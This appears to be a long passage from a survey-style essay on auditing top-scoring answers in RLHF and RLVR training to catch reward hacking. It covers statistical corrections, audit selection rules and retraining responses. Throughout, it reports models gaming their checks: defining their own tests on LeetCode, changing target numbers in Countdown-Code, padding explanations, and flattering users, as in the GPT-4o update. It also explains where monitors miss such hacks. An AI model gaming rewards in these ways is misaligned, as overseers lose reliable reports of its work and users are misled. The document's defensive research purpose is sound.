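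Suppose an automated grader flags 12% of the 1,000 top answers as faulty. Among the 250 that people also check, it flags 10% and people find 14% faulty. The grader's rate on those 250 is four points too low, so adding four points to its 12% rate gives an estimate of 16% for all 1,000.

The audit needs human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate its preference for certain presentation from real quality, and uses a few trusted labels to test any assumption about the difference. If people label a random sample of the band, the corrected estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the grader is, though a poor grader can make it less precise. The original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving automated grades less weight when they predict human labels badly.

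Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, when the pool of unlabelled answers is large, automated grades reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variance in human labels that the grades explain. In the worked case, a grader that catches 60% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good answers has an R² of about 0.34 in the top band, so it would reduce the labels needed there by about a third. Among the other answers, where faults are rare, it would reduce them by only about a tenth.

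Now suppose the hacks that raise the reward model's scores also raise the grader's, so the grader catches only 20% of the faults at the top. The saving there drops to 4%. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that automated raters can become much more biased when developers optimise models against them, as RLHF does with a reward model. Auditors should therefore measure how well the grader predicts human labels within the top band, rather than assume its overall accuracy holds there.

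On ordinary evaluation data, the correction can greatly reduce the number of human ratings needed. Fisch and colleagues applied it separately within ten score bands. On a set of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings gave about as precise an estimate as 600 would have without automated grades. But much of that benefit may come from the bands. When Liu and colleagues first divided answers into ten score bands and took a proportional sample from each for human grading, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bands had already used most of the information in the scores.

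A team auditing its strongest policy often has no better model to use as the grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of human labels needed, and they found an even smaller reduction in their experiments.

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives a method for choosing which answers people label. Each answer's chance of selection is proportional to a model's predicted error on it, and inverse-probability weights keep the estimate unbiased. In tests on survey, census and protein data, the method needed fewer labels than classical methods, in some cases at least 80% fewer.

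For a tail audit, the weakness is the same as with score-based quotas, because a hack that earns a high score is an error the model doesn't predict. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) acknowledges that poor estimates of uncertainty can make the results very noisy, and proposes a more cautious version. Liu and colleagues adapted that version to their question-answering data. The adapted version beat a uniform sample taken after the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat simple proportional sampling from score bands for only four.

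Cost matters too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best fixed share of answers to send to the expensive rater:

√[(c_g / c_h) × E / (V − E)]

where c_g and c_h are the costs of a cheap and an expensive rating, E is the cheap rater's mean squared error, and V is the variance of the expensive ratings. If a human label costs 100 times as much as an automated grade, with V at 0.25 and E at 0.1, people should label about 8% of the answers. Once E gets close to V, the cheap grades aren't worth using. In a test on Chatbot Arena data, an active version of the method estimated GPT-4's win rate over Claude 2.1 to within a typical error of five points for about 40% of the usual cost. The expensive rater in that test was another language model, so the result says little about savings on human labels.

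*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that saves auditors from programming these methods themselves. It has samplers for score bands, uncertain answers, differing costs and whole groups of answers. Fixed quotas and human labels are enough for a first tail audit, and auditors can use those labels to judge whether an automated grader would help next time.

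### Mistakes that spoil the result

Auditors who choose the cut-off after seeing the labels can find a decline among the highest-scoring answers that isn't real. Suppose 10% of answers are faulty at every score level, and auditors label 50 answers in each of ten bands. The worst band will show a fault rate of about 17% on average. Auditors who conclude that the reward model fails in that band are mistaking chance for a real difference, an error known as the optimizer's curse. They can explore different cut-offs in one sample, but they need fresh labels to test the one they choose.

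Testing repeatedly during training causes a similar problem. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and auditors take a fresh sample at each of ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With ten tests on a single growing sample, the chance is about 19%. Auditors can demand stronger evidence at each test, but this requires more data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per test, detecting a drop from 75% to 65% takes 553 pairs per band at each checkpoint instead of 326. Alternatively, auditors can use intervals that remain valid however often they look, and Zrnic and Candès give versions of some of their results with this property. Auditors also need special methods if early results decide which answers people label next, because, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, most work on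 prediction-powered evaluation assumes that early results don't affect this choice.

Near-duplicate answers make a sample look larger than it is. After RLHF, the top answers to a prompt may be nearly identical. If auditors label m answers to each prompt and faults in those answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of labels divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In the worked case, labeling both top answers from each of 125 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, gives 250 labels but only as much information as about 167 independent ones. Taking one top answer from each of 250 prompts avoids this loss. Auditors shouldn't just delete duplicates from the pool, because a hack that appears 500 times matters more than one that appears once. They can label one copy and give it a weight of 500, but it still counts as only one independent observation.

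Some faults are too rare for any practical audit to find by sampling. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers, raters would have to check about 30,000 random answers, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. In the best case for a tail audit, all such faults are in the top 1% by score, so they make up 1% of that band and about 300 labels there are enough. But if the fault occurs once in 10,000 answers even within the top band, raters need about 30,000 top answers, and the policy has to write about three million answers to supply them. Auditors would have to search deliberately for faults that are both this rare and severe, such as instructions that could get someone killed. A search can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find it.

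## Which answers to check, tested in training experiments

The fourth premise of the case for tail audits is that a fixed number of labels helps more on the highest-scoring answers than on others. Raters could instead check random answers, answers whose reward scores are most uncertain, answers to which several reward models give conflicting scores, answers that show a new kind of behaviour, or answers that will most affect the next training update. A fair test of these selection rules gives each the same number of labels and compares the resulting reward models or policies. Most of the experiments compare one such rule with random selection. The most detailed experiment, from October 2026, supports labelling high-reward answers, but mainly those that beat most other answers to the same prompt.

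### Uncertain and disputed answers

The classic way to reduce labelling is to choose the examples a model is least sure of. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried this on the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained an ensemble of reward models and used each selection rule to choose 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons, each time taking the one the rule ranked highest among 16 random candidates. One rule chose the pair whose predicted preference was closest to even, and another chose the pair on which the ensemble disagreed most. A third, Thompson sampling, picked a random member of the ensemble and chose the candidate that member rewarded most, so it favoured high scores, much as a tail audit does. Over five training runs, none of the rules clearly beat random choice.

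The researchers suggest two reasons. When the model's prediction is close to even, people often disagree too, so the model learns little from one more judgment. The ensemble's disagreement also correlated only weakly with its mistakes (a rank correlation of at most 0.36), perhaps because all its members started from the same pretrained model. However, the study measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the highest-scoring answers.

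Later results are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares uncertainty-based selection with random pairs under the same labelling budget, while the policy is learning from the labels, and finds random pairs hard to beat. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new measure of uncertainty consistently beat existing selection rules on both reward model accuracy and best-of-n sampling. The choice of starting model may explain some of the difference. *RewardUQ* (2026) suggests that most earlier studies would have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling.

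Another way to choose which answers to check is by the reward model's uncertainty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger language model during training and uses its judgments in the policy's next update. Like score-based quotas, this rule would miss a bad answer that the reward model confidently scores highly.

Disagreement between reward models has a more basic weakness, because it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. If there are J judges and all these parts are independent, then

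variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

If five judges share an error with a variance of 0.5 and each also has its own error with a variance of 0.1, their average score has an error variance of 0.52, but their disagreement is only 0.08. If another five judges share no error and each has its own error with a variance of 0.6, their average score has an error variance of 0.12 and their disagreement is 0.48. An auditor guided by disagreement would be more suspicious of the second panel, although its average score is far more reliable. Training probably makes this problem worse, because a policy rewarded for the average score gains more from answers that all the judges overrate than from answers that only one overrates.

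In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared their method with a defence that uses disagreement between reward models to find flaws. That defence left considerably more flattery and cheating on code tests, which they attributed to biases the reward models had learned from the same data.

Their method trains an auditor instead. One language model searches for answers that exploit a fixed reward model, while a classifier learns to tell these answers from genuine ones by reading the reward model's internal activations. In later training, the classifier reduces the reward for any answer it flags as a likely exploit. It can check every answer, and raters could start with the ones it flags. But raters would still have to confirm that those answers are exploits, because the classifier learns what an exploit looks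 like partly from a formula that compares answers inside the reward model, not from people's verdicts.

### What training records cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers can't, in general, find hacks without labels by studying the rewards and answers that training produces. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on automatic pass/fail checks.

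The proof compares a world where every answer the verifier accepts is right with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so the policy earns the same rewards, changes in the same way and leaves the same kind of record. A monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both. If it detects hacking 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time when there is no hacking.

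Knowing that hacks exist doesn't reveal which answers are hacks. Any accepted answer could be right in one world and wrong in another, with hacks present in both. A monitor that can't tell these worlds apart will misjudge that answer at least half the time in one of them. The same reasoning applies to suppressing hacks without labels. In some other world that fits the record, the hacks and the right answers are swapped, so an update that makes hacks rarer in one world makes right answers rarer in the other.

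The proofs assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a right answer, and they require a method to work in every possible world. A person who reads the answers knows more than the record contains, for example that a program shouldn't replace the tests it has to pass. So the proofs rule out monitors that rely only on the verifier's verdicts, but not those that also use other knowledge.

The team also tested how many audits a policy needs. They trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong in the others. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

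Moya and colleagues then audited accepted answers at random and pushed the policy away from the hacks they caught, in a direction chosen to keep the acceptance rate growing as before. The model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% of the time when they audited a quarter. Random selection probably worked this well because copying the hint was the main hack, so each hack caught was typical of the rest. When *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested an adapted version of the method on a coding task, hacking rose to 65% of answers. The adapted version had lost the original's guarantees, but the result shows that random audits with this correction don't work everywhere.

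### New kinds of behaviour

Auditors can also find what to check by comparing the top-scoring answers with earlier ones. A sentence of self-praise means little on its own, but it is suspicious if the early answers had none and most of the top-scoring ones now have one.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether a detector could find when a hack begins. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with a rubric grader and added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers dated the start of each hack by two signs: a growing gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the spread of the feature among high-scoring answers. The earliest hack began at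 step 68 and the latest at step 478. Hacks began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

The detector was a language model agent that saw prompts, answers, scores and rubrics but did not know about the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the change occurred and narrowed down when it began. The best version dated the start of five of the six hacks to within 16 steps. It was 82 steps late on the sixth, a formatting hack that spread so gradually that the researchers' estimates of its start differ by more than 100 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six hacks, and the one that could also see the scores did no better than the other.

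Auditors could use the same comparison to choose which answers to label, by sending raters high-scoring answers with features that have recently become common. Each of the six hacks came from a single planted feature, and every run in the comparison contained a hack, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. The study also didn't test whether labels on new behaviour would improve a policy more than labels on a plain sample of top-scoring answers.

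### Labelling where the policy will go

Another approach is to predict which answers training will make common and label them before the main run. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which draws answers from a policy optimised against the current judge, giving extra weight to that policy's rarer answers. It then uses experts' labels on the sampled answers to correct the judge.

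They show the advantage in a simple model with one good answer and K bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose K is 100, the starting policy writes a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, and each label corrects the judge only on the answer it covers. By their theorem, if optimisation is strong enough, about 1,500 labels chosen by envelope sampling will correct all 100 errors with 95% probability. The same number of labels on the starting policy's answers would correct one or two.

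Experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery gave a similar result. Hacking persisted with labels on the starting policy's ordinary answers, but labels on envelope samples reduced it. This is good evidence for premise 4 when the comparison is with a random sample from the starting policy. It is weaker evidence for auditing the top 1% of that policy's answers, because the envelope samples came from answers that optimisation had already made more common. The theory also assumes that the judge is not too far from the experts, which developers usually can't check in advance.

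### Answers that drive the next update

A pass/fail check gives every accepted answer the same score, so auditors can't use scores to decide which to audit first. But some accepted answers affect training much more than others, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (October 2026) uses this difference to choose which ones to label.

The paper studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares K answers to the same prompt, as in the training of GLM-5. An answer's advantage, the push that training gives it, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose k answers pass with reward a, and the others fail with reward b. A passing answer is then (a − b)(K − k)/K above the average, and the standard deviation is (a − b)√(k(K − k)/(K(K − 1))). Dividing one by the other gives the advantage of each passing answer:

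√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk))

For K = 16, the formula gives these values:

| Answers that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each | Sum over all that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.12 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A hack is therefore reinforced most when few other answers to the same prompt pass. If every passing answer is a hack, a group of answers with one pass pushes the model towards hacking as much in total as a group with 15, but auditors need only one label to deal with it instead of 15. Each label is therefore more useful in a group with few passes, unless the passing answers there are much less likely to be hacks.

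The paper's rule sorts the groups in each batch by their number of passes, then audits whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until it has checked a set share of all the passing answers. The researchers prove that this rule leaves the smallest total push towards hacks if a label's value never rises with the number of passes. The proof compares it only with other rules that choose whole groups by pass count and give every caught hack the same reward.

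The experiments trained a four-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems. The weak check could run a test function supplied by the answer, so a wrong program could pass. The strong check was the problem's real test suite. Each run started from a policy that hacked in 24% of its answers and lasted 40 steps of 256 answers each. Audits could cover up to one third of the passing answers. Every audit rule gave caught hacks the same penalty.

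| Audit rule | Hack rate in the last ten steps | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first (three runs) | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Random groups (three runs) | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Random single answers (three runs) | 46–56% | about 2,650 on average |
| No audit (one run) | 53% | 0 |

Low-pass audits needed about half as many labels because the budget was a share of the passing answers, which became fewer once hacking stopped. The two group-based rules differed much less in hit rate than in results. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the answers labeled in low-pass groups were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% in random groups. Counting only the hacks found per label would have greatly understated the benefit of choosing the right groups.

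Policies trained with random-group audits also hacked on problems they had not trained on, in 49% to 62% of answers, compared with at most 0.3% for policies trained with low-pass audits. The two kinds of policy solved about the same share of these problems, so on this task low-pass audits prevented nearly all the hacking without making the model better at programming.

On a second task, Countdown-Code, a three-billion-parameter model solves arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by changing the target number. One run with random-group audits ended with a 50% hack rate, compared with 0.08% for low-pass audits. On this task, the low-pass policy's accuracy on new problems was also 5.3 percentage points higher.

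### The penalty for a caught hack

The choice of which answers to check made no difference when the penalty for caught hacks was too mild. The obvious penalty, lowering a caught hack's reward to b, the reward for any failed answer, is too mild in this sense. If every passing answer in a group is a caught hack, all the answers end up with the same reward and the advantages are zero. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages those hacks, and hacks in unaudited groups still earn their full reward.

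The researchers instead gave caught hacks a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for a pass and b is the reward for a failure. This is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. On LeetCode, a pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught hack earned −2.5. In a group with four caught hacks and twelve failures, this penalty changes each hack's advantage from 1.68 to −1.68.

In single runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step, hacking remained at 46% when caught hacks received the failure reward but fell to 0.04% when they received a reward of −2.5. Auditing eight random groups with the failure reward left hacking at 42%. In three later runs, the team checked every passing answer but gave caught hacks only the failure reward, and between 1% and 21% of late answers were still hacks. Full checking with the lower reward left no hacks among late answers.

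Late in the runs with random-group audits, 84% to 95% of all answers defined their own tests. Many of these answers also passed the real tests and earned full reward, so even correct answers continued to reinforce the behaviour behind the hacks.

### Where the predictions failed

The researchers also tried to predict each run's outcome from its starting policy. They added up the advantages of all the hacks on about 1,000 prompts after the planned audits, and predicted that hacking would persist if the sum was positive and disappear if it was negative. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had been registered in advance. For instance, the researchers correctly predicted that low-pass audits would fail on LeetCode with a budget of 10% of the passing answers and succeed with 20%.

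The three registered predictions that failed were near misses, because those runs ended between the thresholds for success and failure. One of those runs had a budget of 10% and a much harsher penalty of −11.5. Hacking fell to 2% midway and then began to rise. Based on the final policy, the researchers predicted that hacking would stay below 10% if training continued, but it reached 41%.

The size of the sum was a poor predictor of how much hacking occurred. An adaptive rule that could audit part of a group made the sum more negative than low-pass audits did, but it ended with more hacking (48% compared with 31%) in a test that started from a later checkpoint. The researchers couldn't establish why. The sum leaves out how the other answers in a batch change the policy, and auditing only part of a group adds noise.

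How well low-pass audits work also depends on when they start, because a rule that works while a hack is spreading can miss it once it is widespread. In the runs with the milder penalty, hacking spread until more than 80% of hacks were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 answers passed. The groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than random groups.

A better rule than low-pass auditing is still possible. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) introduced a method for labeling the answers whose advantage would change the most if the true verdict were known. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested this criterion on Countdown-Code with the true verdicts already known. With 648 labels, it suppressed hacking as well as low-pass audits did with 1,403. Real auditors, however, would have to guess which verdicts will turn out to be wrong.

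### Estimating the damage or stopping it

In a blog post called *Audit the group, not the patch*, Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) favour auditing groups with more passes. According to *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, they used a fixed set of coding agents' attempts and trained no model. They favoured these groups to reduce the variance when estimating, from a few audits, the training signal that a full audit would give. Their goal resembles that of auditors who want an overall fault rate, whereas auditing groups with few passes is meant to stop the hacks that gain the most, even though it biases the training signal.

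*Audit Where Hacks Pay* tried their correction in training. It audited every group with the same probability and used inverse-probability weighting to scale up the resulting changes in advantages. On LeetCode, this cut hacking to below 2% in two of three runs and to 3.4% in the third. On Countdown-Code, the final hacking rate was between 0.35% and 2.2%, but the policies' accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with low-pass audits.

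The loss of accuracy probably came from the noise added by scaling up a few audits. The signal that the correction tries to estimate was not the cause, because policies trained with full audits were about as accurate as those trained with low-pass audits. In one further run, the researchers used unequal audit probabilities, with weights chosen to reduce the variance of the corrected advantages. Groups with fewer passes were more likely to be audited, and the policy recovered most of the lost accuracy. On this task, at least, reducing variance did not require favouring groups with more passes.

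### From automatic checks to human raters

GRPO can also use graded scores, with the same formula for advantages. Suppose one answer to a prompt scores 6 and the other 15 score 5. The top answer has an advantage of 3.75, the largest possible in a group of 16. If all 16 answers to another prompt score 9, each has an advantage of zero. An audit of the highest scores over all prompts would pick the answers that score 9, although they have no effect on the next update. To protect training, auditors should look first at answers that score far above the others for the same prompt. This advice extrapolates from experiments that used pass/fail rewards.

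With graded rewards, the direction of the errors also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions, for which a program can calculate exactly which facts mattered. One of their graded rewards checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient for the decision, so it couldn't penalise irrelevant ones. When they tested this reward before training on explanations of known quality, it gave the worse of two explanations the higher score 21% of the time, and its errors were mostly scores that were too high. During training, the policy learned to pad its explanations, and the reward reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

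Rewards that kept explanations in roughly the right order did no harm, and random errors weakened learning but did not produce a hack. In the original experiments, rewards that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that scored them too low, for a given rate of wrong choices. The size of the damage did not replicate, so that ratio is only a rough guide. Still, these results are a reason to look first for overrated answers, which should be overrepresented among the highest scores.

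Human raters are less reliable than the strong checks in these experiments, which the researchers treated as always right. Suppose a hack is the only passing answer out of 16, and raters who audit it catch it with probability d. Its average advantage is then

3.75(1 − d) − 3.75d = 3.75(1 − 2d)

This is negative only if raters catch more than half of such hacks. If they catch 35%, as in one of Wen's reading experiments, the average advantage would be about 1.1, so training would reinforce the hack even if raters checked every case. A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone caught hack an advantage of −3.75 at any reward below b. When raters wrongly reject the only correct answer in a group, training pushes the policy away from it just as strongly. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* warns that if the strong check has blind spots, training will push the policy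 towards them.

Raters would also have to work quickly. The low-pass audits on LeetCode used about 1,350 labels in runs that took about two hours. At two minutes per answer, that is 45 hours of rating, so more than 20 people would have to work throughout the run.

The models in these experiments were small, with half a billion to four billion parameters. The audits on LeetCode and Countdown-Code began when about a quarter of the answers were already hacks. The experiments don't show whether low-pass audits would catch a hack earlier, when it appears only once in 1,000 answers, or about once every four steps in batches of 256.

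## Acting on audit results in human-feedback pipelines

The fifth premise of the case for tail audits is that developers can act on the findings in time. After a bad result, they can retrain the reward model, stop training earlier, choose answers from a lower score band, cap or reshape high scores, or hold back a release. Retraining has the strongest evidence, and some companies have done it every few weeks. The evidence for the other responses comes mostly from single episodes and calculation.

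### Retraining the reward model

Bai and colleagues used iterated online RLHF to make up for the shortage of high-scoring answers in their training data. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons.

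Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the new policies also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and another on the same number of comparisons drawn equally from the starting model, best-of-n sampling and the online policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

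This is the closest test of whether labels on high-scoring answers lead to a better policy, but it tests collecting data near the top of the score range, not auditing. The crowdworkers compared whatever the improved policies wrote, without deliberate oversampling of the highest-scoring answers, and the new data wasn't collected in response to a measured fault rate. Half of the added comparisons came from best-of-n, so the result doesn't show how much the weekly rounds contributed. The training prompts also differed, because the team took them partly from each dataset. Since crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the outcome, any mistake they shared would have looked like an improvement.

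Meta followed a similar routine on a much larger scale for *Llama 2*. Annotators supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and the developers trained five successive RLHF versions. Before each round, they gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers to keep the reward model accurate on them. Three annotators also graded answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores matched their grades well overall. The developers checked whether the reward model was diverging from a second one trained on public data. They saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason, but only a run without updates could confirm this.

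In one of those rounds, the third version learned only from the second version's best answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds fixed this, so developers who retrain on audited answers should keep the older data too.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast a reward model can go out of date. It describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on each new batch of comparisons, before and after the team added that batch to the training data.

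| New batch | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on older batches hardly changed. In a second set of comparisons, where annotators chatted with the model themselves, the outdated reward models were right only 50% to 55% of the time, and retraining raised this to 63% to 67%. These gains are large, but they were measured on all the answers in a batch, not just the highest-scoring ones. The batches may also have differed in their prompts, not only in the policies that wrote the answers.

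A team that collects one vote per pair could easily miss such a gain. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy against one randomly chosen vote per pair from 59.0% to only 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with a small policy, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in grader and collecting 1,000 new comparisons in each round. In the first round, the grader's scores collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the scores no longer collapsed, even when the new reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh labels helped without a larger dataset.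 Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round this used four times as much data.

The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained, even though the experiment treated the grader's labels as always right.

An audit of a few hundred answers usually provides too little data to retrain a reward model by itself. Gao's reward models needed roughly 2,000 comparisons, and Anthropic's mixed dataset had about 15,000 from the online policies alone. Poor audit results are therefore mainly a reason to collect a much larger batch.

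A narrow fault may need a smaller fix. Nie and colleagues found that their model often answered Hindi speakers in English and that the reward model favoured those answers. They collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and added training examples based on the failures. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### Stopping earlier or trusting high scores less

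The same project is the best example of a team deciding to optimise less. The reward model scored the twelfth version's answers to users' prompts above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the twelfth version won only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long trial with real users, the share who engaged with the characters barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

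The team concluded that it had over-optimised, and decided to keep later versions' win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. However, the team based the limit on only one failure, and it also changed its data and annotation guidelines to curb a surge in emoji. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the warning came from comparing two automatic win rates, which required no new human labels.

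Over-optimisation can be hard to undo if training stops too late. Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round from the previous round's policy instead of the original model. This policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though each later round used a newly trained reward model. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. A developer whose audit reveals serious over-optimisation should therefore consider returning to an earlier checkpoint as well as replacing the reward model.

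There is much less evidence for choosing from a lower score band or capping high scores. In Khalaf's simulation, a rule that sometimes passed over the highest-scoring answer did better than best-of-n, but the researchers had deliberately put the errors among the highest scores. Zhang's formula for the ideal policy allows a rough comparison of the options. The table shows how often the chosen answer would beat a random one from the starting model, with β = 0.02 unless stated otherwise.

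| Response | Reward model makes no mistakes | Reward model puts the worst 1% on top |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.980 | 0.597 |
| Optimise less, with β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.815 |
| Give the whole top tenth the same score | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Draw evenly from the 90th to 99th percentiles | 0.945 | 0.955 |

All three changes help a great deal if the worst answers have the top scores, and lose between 3.5 and 8 points if the reward model was right. Drawing from a lower band does best here because the auditor knows exactly where the bad answers begin. A cap requires less precise knowledge, but bad answers above it are as likely to be picked as good ones.

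These figures depend on the faults staying where the audit found them. That is a reasonable assumption for best-of-n, where the policy doesn't change. In training, a policy could learn to write hacks that score just below the forbidden band. A cap also removes the differences between high scores, so the policy would learn little from its best answers. Penalising only the hacks that auditors catch, as in the LeetCode experiments, avoids both problems if the auditors are reliable.

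### Holding back a release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

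Before the launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. The company had to decide whether to act on the testers' unease or the favourable figures, and it launched the update.

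The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't describe a tail audit, so we can only infer whether one would have caught the problem. If ordinary raters had chosen the answers they preferred, the audit would probably have passed the update, because the users in the trial liked it and the new reward came from the same kind of approval. Experts asked specifically about flattery would probably have noticed it, especially if they had compared the new model's highest-scoring answers with the old model's answers to the same prompts. They could have started with answers that the user-feedback reward scored much higher than the main reward did.

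Even then, a random sample might have been enough, because users noticed the behaviour within days. The experts' verdict would also have been another human judgment that conflicted with good metrics, and the company had already overruled one such judgment. An audit can stop a release only if developers agree, preferably before seeing the result, that a bad one will block it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches when qualitative signals indicate problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials look good.

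### What companies have disclosed

The experts in OpenAI's account chatted with a finished model rather than judging the answers that had earned the highest rewards in training. A later investigation, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), came closer to judging those answers. It looked into a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that grew over several models. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators eventually used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

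An audit of the reward signal led OpenAI to remove that reward and filter the words out of its training data. The audit began only after the habit had reached users, and its comparison relied on software.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour, and the judges also found faults that users apparently couldn't perceive. Because the judges look for unhappy users, they could easily miss a flattering answer that pleased someone.

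Anthropic reviews training material on a large scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists choosing between answers, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers, and includes reviews of training data in its alignment assessment. The cards for two later models also have sections on monitoring behaviour during training and reviewing training data. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used summarisation tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. People could not read that many closely, so this kind of review differs from having raters judge a sample of top-scoring answers.

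At Meta, Nie and colleagues automatically compared high-scoring and low-scoring answers on features such as length, formatting and emoji. They did the same for answers that best-of-n selection had accepted or rejected. These comparisons can reveal a stylistic hack with little effort, but only if someone has thought to measure the relevant feature.

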